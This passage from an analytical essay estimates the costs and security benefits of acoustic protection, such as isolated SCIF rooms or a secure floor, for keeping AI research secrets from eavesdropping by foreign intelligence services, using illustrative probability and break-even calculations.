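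The prices per square foot come from Plante Moran. All the other figures are assumptions. Each sweep costs $15,000. Security staff cost $200,000 each, and the floor needs ten of them while the full move needs forty. People who use the isolated rooms lose an hour a week, and people who work in a secure area all day lose 10% of their output.

| | Four isolated rooms | One secure floor | All research |
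|---|---|---|---|
| Area, square feet | 1,200 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per square foot | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Construction | $1.2 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Sweeps or security staff, per year | $0.2 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Lost research time, per year | $1.5 million | $12 million | $60 million |
| Total over five years | $9.7 million | $80 million | $390 million |

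Lost research time makes up about three quarters of the total in every column, so the total depends most on the least certain assumption, which is how much output researchers would lose. If the full move reduced their output by 20%, it would cost $690 million over five years. If the reduction were 2%, it would cost $150 million. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed that outside auditors examine AI models in SCIFs, wrote that the rooms give "a lot of security for a little investment". They also asked whether an auditor's productivity would fall by 20%, by half or to a tenth, and left the answer to later work. Researchers would work in such rooms for years, while an auditor might spend a week in one.

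A lab seeking accreditation would have reason to choose a single secure floor. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, an article from the Society of American Military Engineers, says most officials prefer as few separate secure spaces as possible because that simplifies construction and monitoring. A lab that doesn't need accreditation can put isolated rooms wherever its teams sit.

### How much risk the rooms remove

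Suppose a foreign service tries to steal a particular secret within a year. It has a 50% chance of success through an insider, 50% through the network and 10% by listening to a room. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.775

Removing the audio route completely lowers the service's total chance of getting the secret from 77.5% to 75%. The reduction is small because three times out of four the service would have got the secret some other way. Cutting the chance of getting it through an insider from 50% to 10% would lower the total to 59.5%, a reduction about seven times as large.

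Now suppose the lab has cut the insider and network chances to 0.1 each. The total risk is 0.271, and soundproofing lowers it to 0.19. That reduction of 0.081 is over three times as large as before. All these figures are illustrative. Closing one route reduces the total risk by that route's chance of success multiplied by the chance that every other route fails, so each improvement to network security makes a soundproof room more valuable.

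An option pays for itself if a theft would cost the lab at least the option's yearly cost divided by the risk it removes. The table spreads construction costs over five years and generously assumes that each option removes all the audio risk for the secrets it covers.

| | Yearly cost | Break-even loss, other routes open | Break-even loss, other routes mostly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four isolated rooms | $1.9 million | $78 million | $24 million |
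| One secure floor | $16 million | $640 million | $198 million |
| All research | $78 million | $3.1 billion | $963 million |

If a single good method can save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars in computation, the isolated rooms look like a reasonable purchase even in a lab with weak network security. The table makes the larger options look worse than they are, because a secure floor also makes it harder to carry out documents and photograph screens. A lab that moves all its research to a secure floor for those reasons shouldn't attribute the whole cost to preventing eavesdropping.

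### Whether acoustics should come last

Real attackers may not try every route. If an intelligence service picks only its best one, it succeeds half the time through an insider or the network, and blocking audio doesn't lower the risk. Acoustic protection reduces the risk only when listening is the service's best route. If the lab cut the insider and network chances to 5% each, audio at 10% would be the best route, and closing it would halve the risk. On this view, a lab should deal with insiders and the network before acoustics.

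This argument treats the routes as alternatives, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real operation to combine several methods. A recruiter can learn from overheard talk which researcher is angry about his pay, and a hacker can learn which project's files to look for. Suppose that what the service hears raises its chance of succeeding through an insider from 40% to 50%. Removing audio from the leaky lab then lowers the total from 0.775 to 0.70, a reduction of 0.075 instead of 0.025. But the link between routes can also make acoustic protection less valuable. If the person most likely to plant a recorder is an employee, as prosecutors allege happened at OpenAI, then searching staff at the exit protects against both routes, and soundproofing adds less.

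The 10% chance for audio is also harder to check than the other two, because a recorder leaves fewer traces than a network intruder. That makes a low estimate less reliable, though it doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

The strongest argument against waiting is construction time. A lab can start requiring hardware keys for logins within weeks, but building a secure floor takes longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise starting early, which keeps the option open even when the lab is unsure when it will need the floor.

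The price of that option can be estimated roughly. Suppose the lab has a 30% chance of needing the secure floor within a few years, by which time it will have mostly closed the other routes. If it waits until the need arises to build, it goes without the floor for 18 months. The expected risk of theft from waiting is 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.081, or about 0.036. Building now wastes $10 million if the need never comes, an expected waste of $7 million. Building early is therefore worthwhile if a theft would cost the lab more than about $190 million. The estimate ignores interest and assumes that the lab uses the floor as ordinary offices until it needs the restrictions.

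Cheaper preparation makes sense at much lower values. A lab that is fitting out offices anyway can run the walls of some meeting rooms up to the structural ceiling, seal the ducts and choose a floor with no neighbours next to the research teams. At the Army's $76 per square foot, insulating ten meeting rooms of 300 square feet each would cost about $230,000 in 2012 prices. Most of the case for doing acoustics last is that phone bans, compartments and the end of remote work slow research. Better walls alone don't, and a lab can introduce the other measures later.

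### Short-lived secrets and a few sensitive conversations

These sums use the full value of a stolen secret, but some of that value is gone before a thief can use it. Suppose an insight loses value evenly until rivals rediscover it, and the thief needs three months to train a model with it. A secret that lasts two years would keep about 88% of its value for the thief, and one that lasts four months would keep 25%. For four-month secrets, the isolated rooms would break even at a loss of about $310 million in the leaky lab and $96 million in the well-defended one. If a recorder also takes a month to reach the thief, a four-month secret has no value left by the time the model is trained. The lab would then have little reason to protect conversations about it, unless the thief can use the idea without a long training run.

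The protection can be worth its cost for a few conversations. The model's probabilities apply to each secret separately, and they can differ widely within one lab. A training recipe in a chat channel with 200 members is exposed to insiders and hackers however well the meeting room is protected. But if only twelve people know a new result and nobody has written it down, few insiders can leak it and hackers have no record to steal. Even a lab with poor network security may then be in the 0.081 case for that secret. The early news that o1's method worked may have been such a secret for a while.

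A lab can protect conversations like these without moving everyone. If the 600 researchers each spend ten hours a week in meetings of five, they fill 1,200 room-hours a week. Four isolated rooms, each used 30 hours a week, could hold a tenth of those meetings. If that tenth contained half of what an eavesdropper would want, the lab would get half the acoustic benefit of a full move for about 2.5% of the cost.

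Someone has to recognise the sensitive tenth of discussions in advance, which is difficult because people often have good ideas at lunch. If a lab holds those discussions in four rooms, an eavesdropper also knows where to listen, so the lab has to keep up the phone ban and the sweeps for as long as it uses the rooms.
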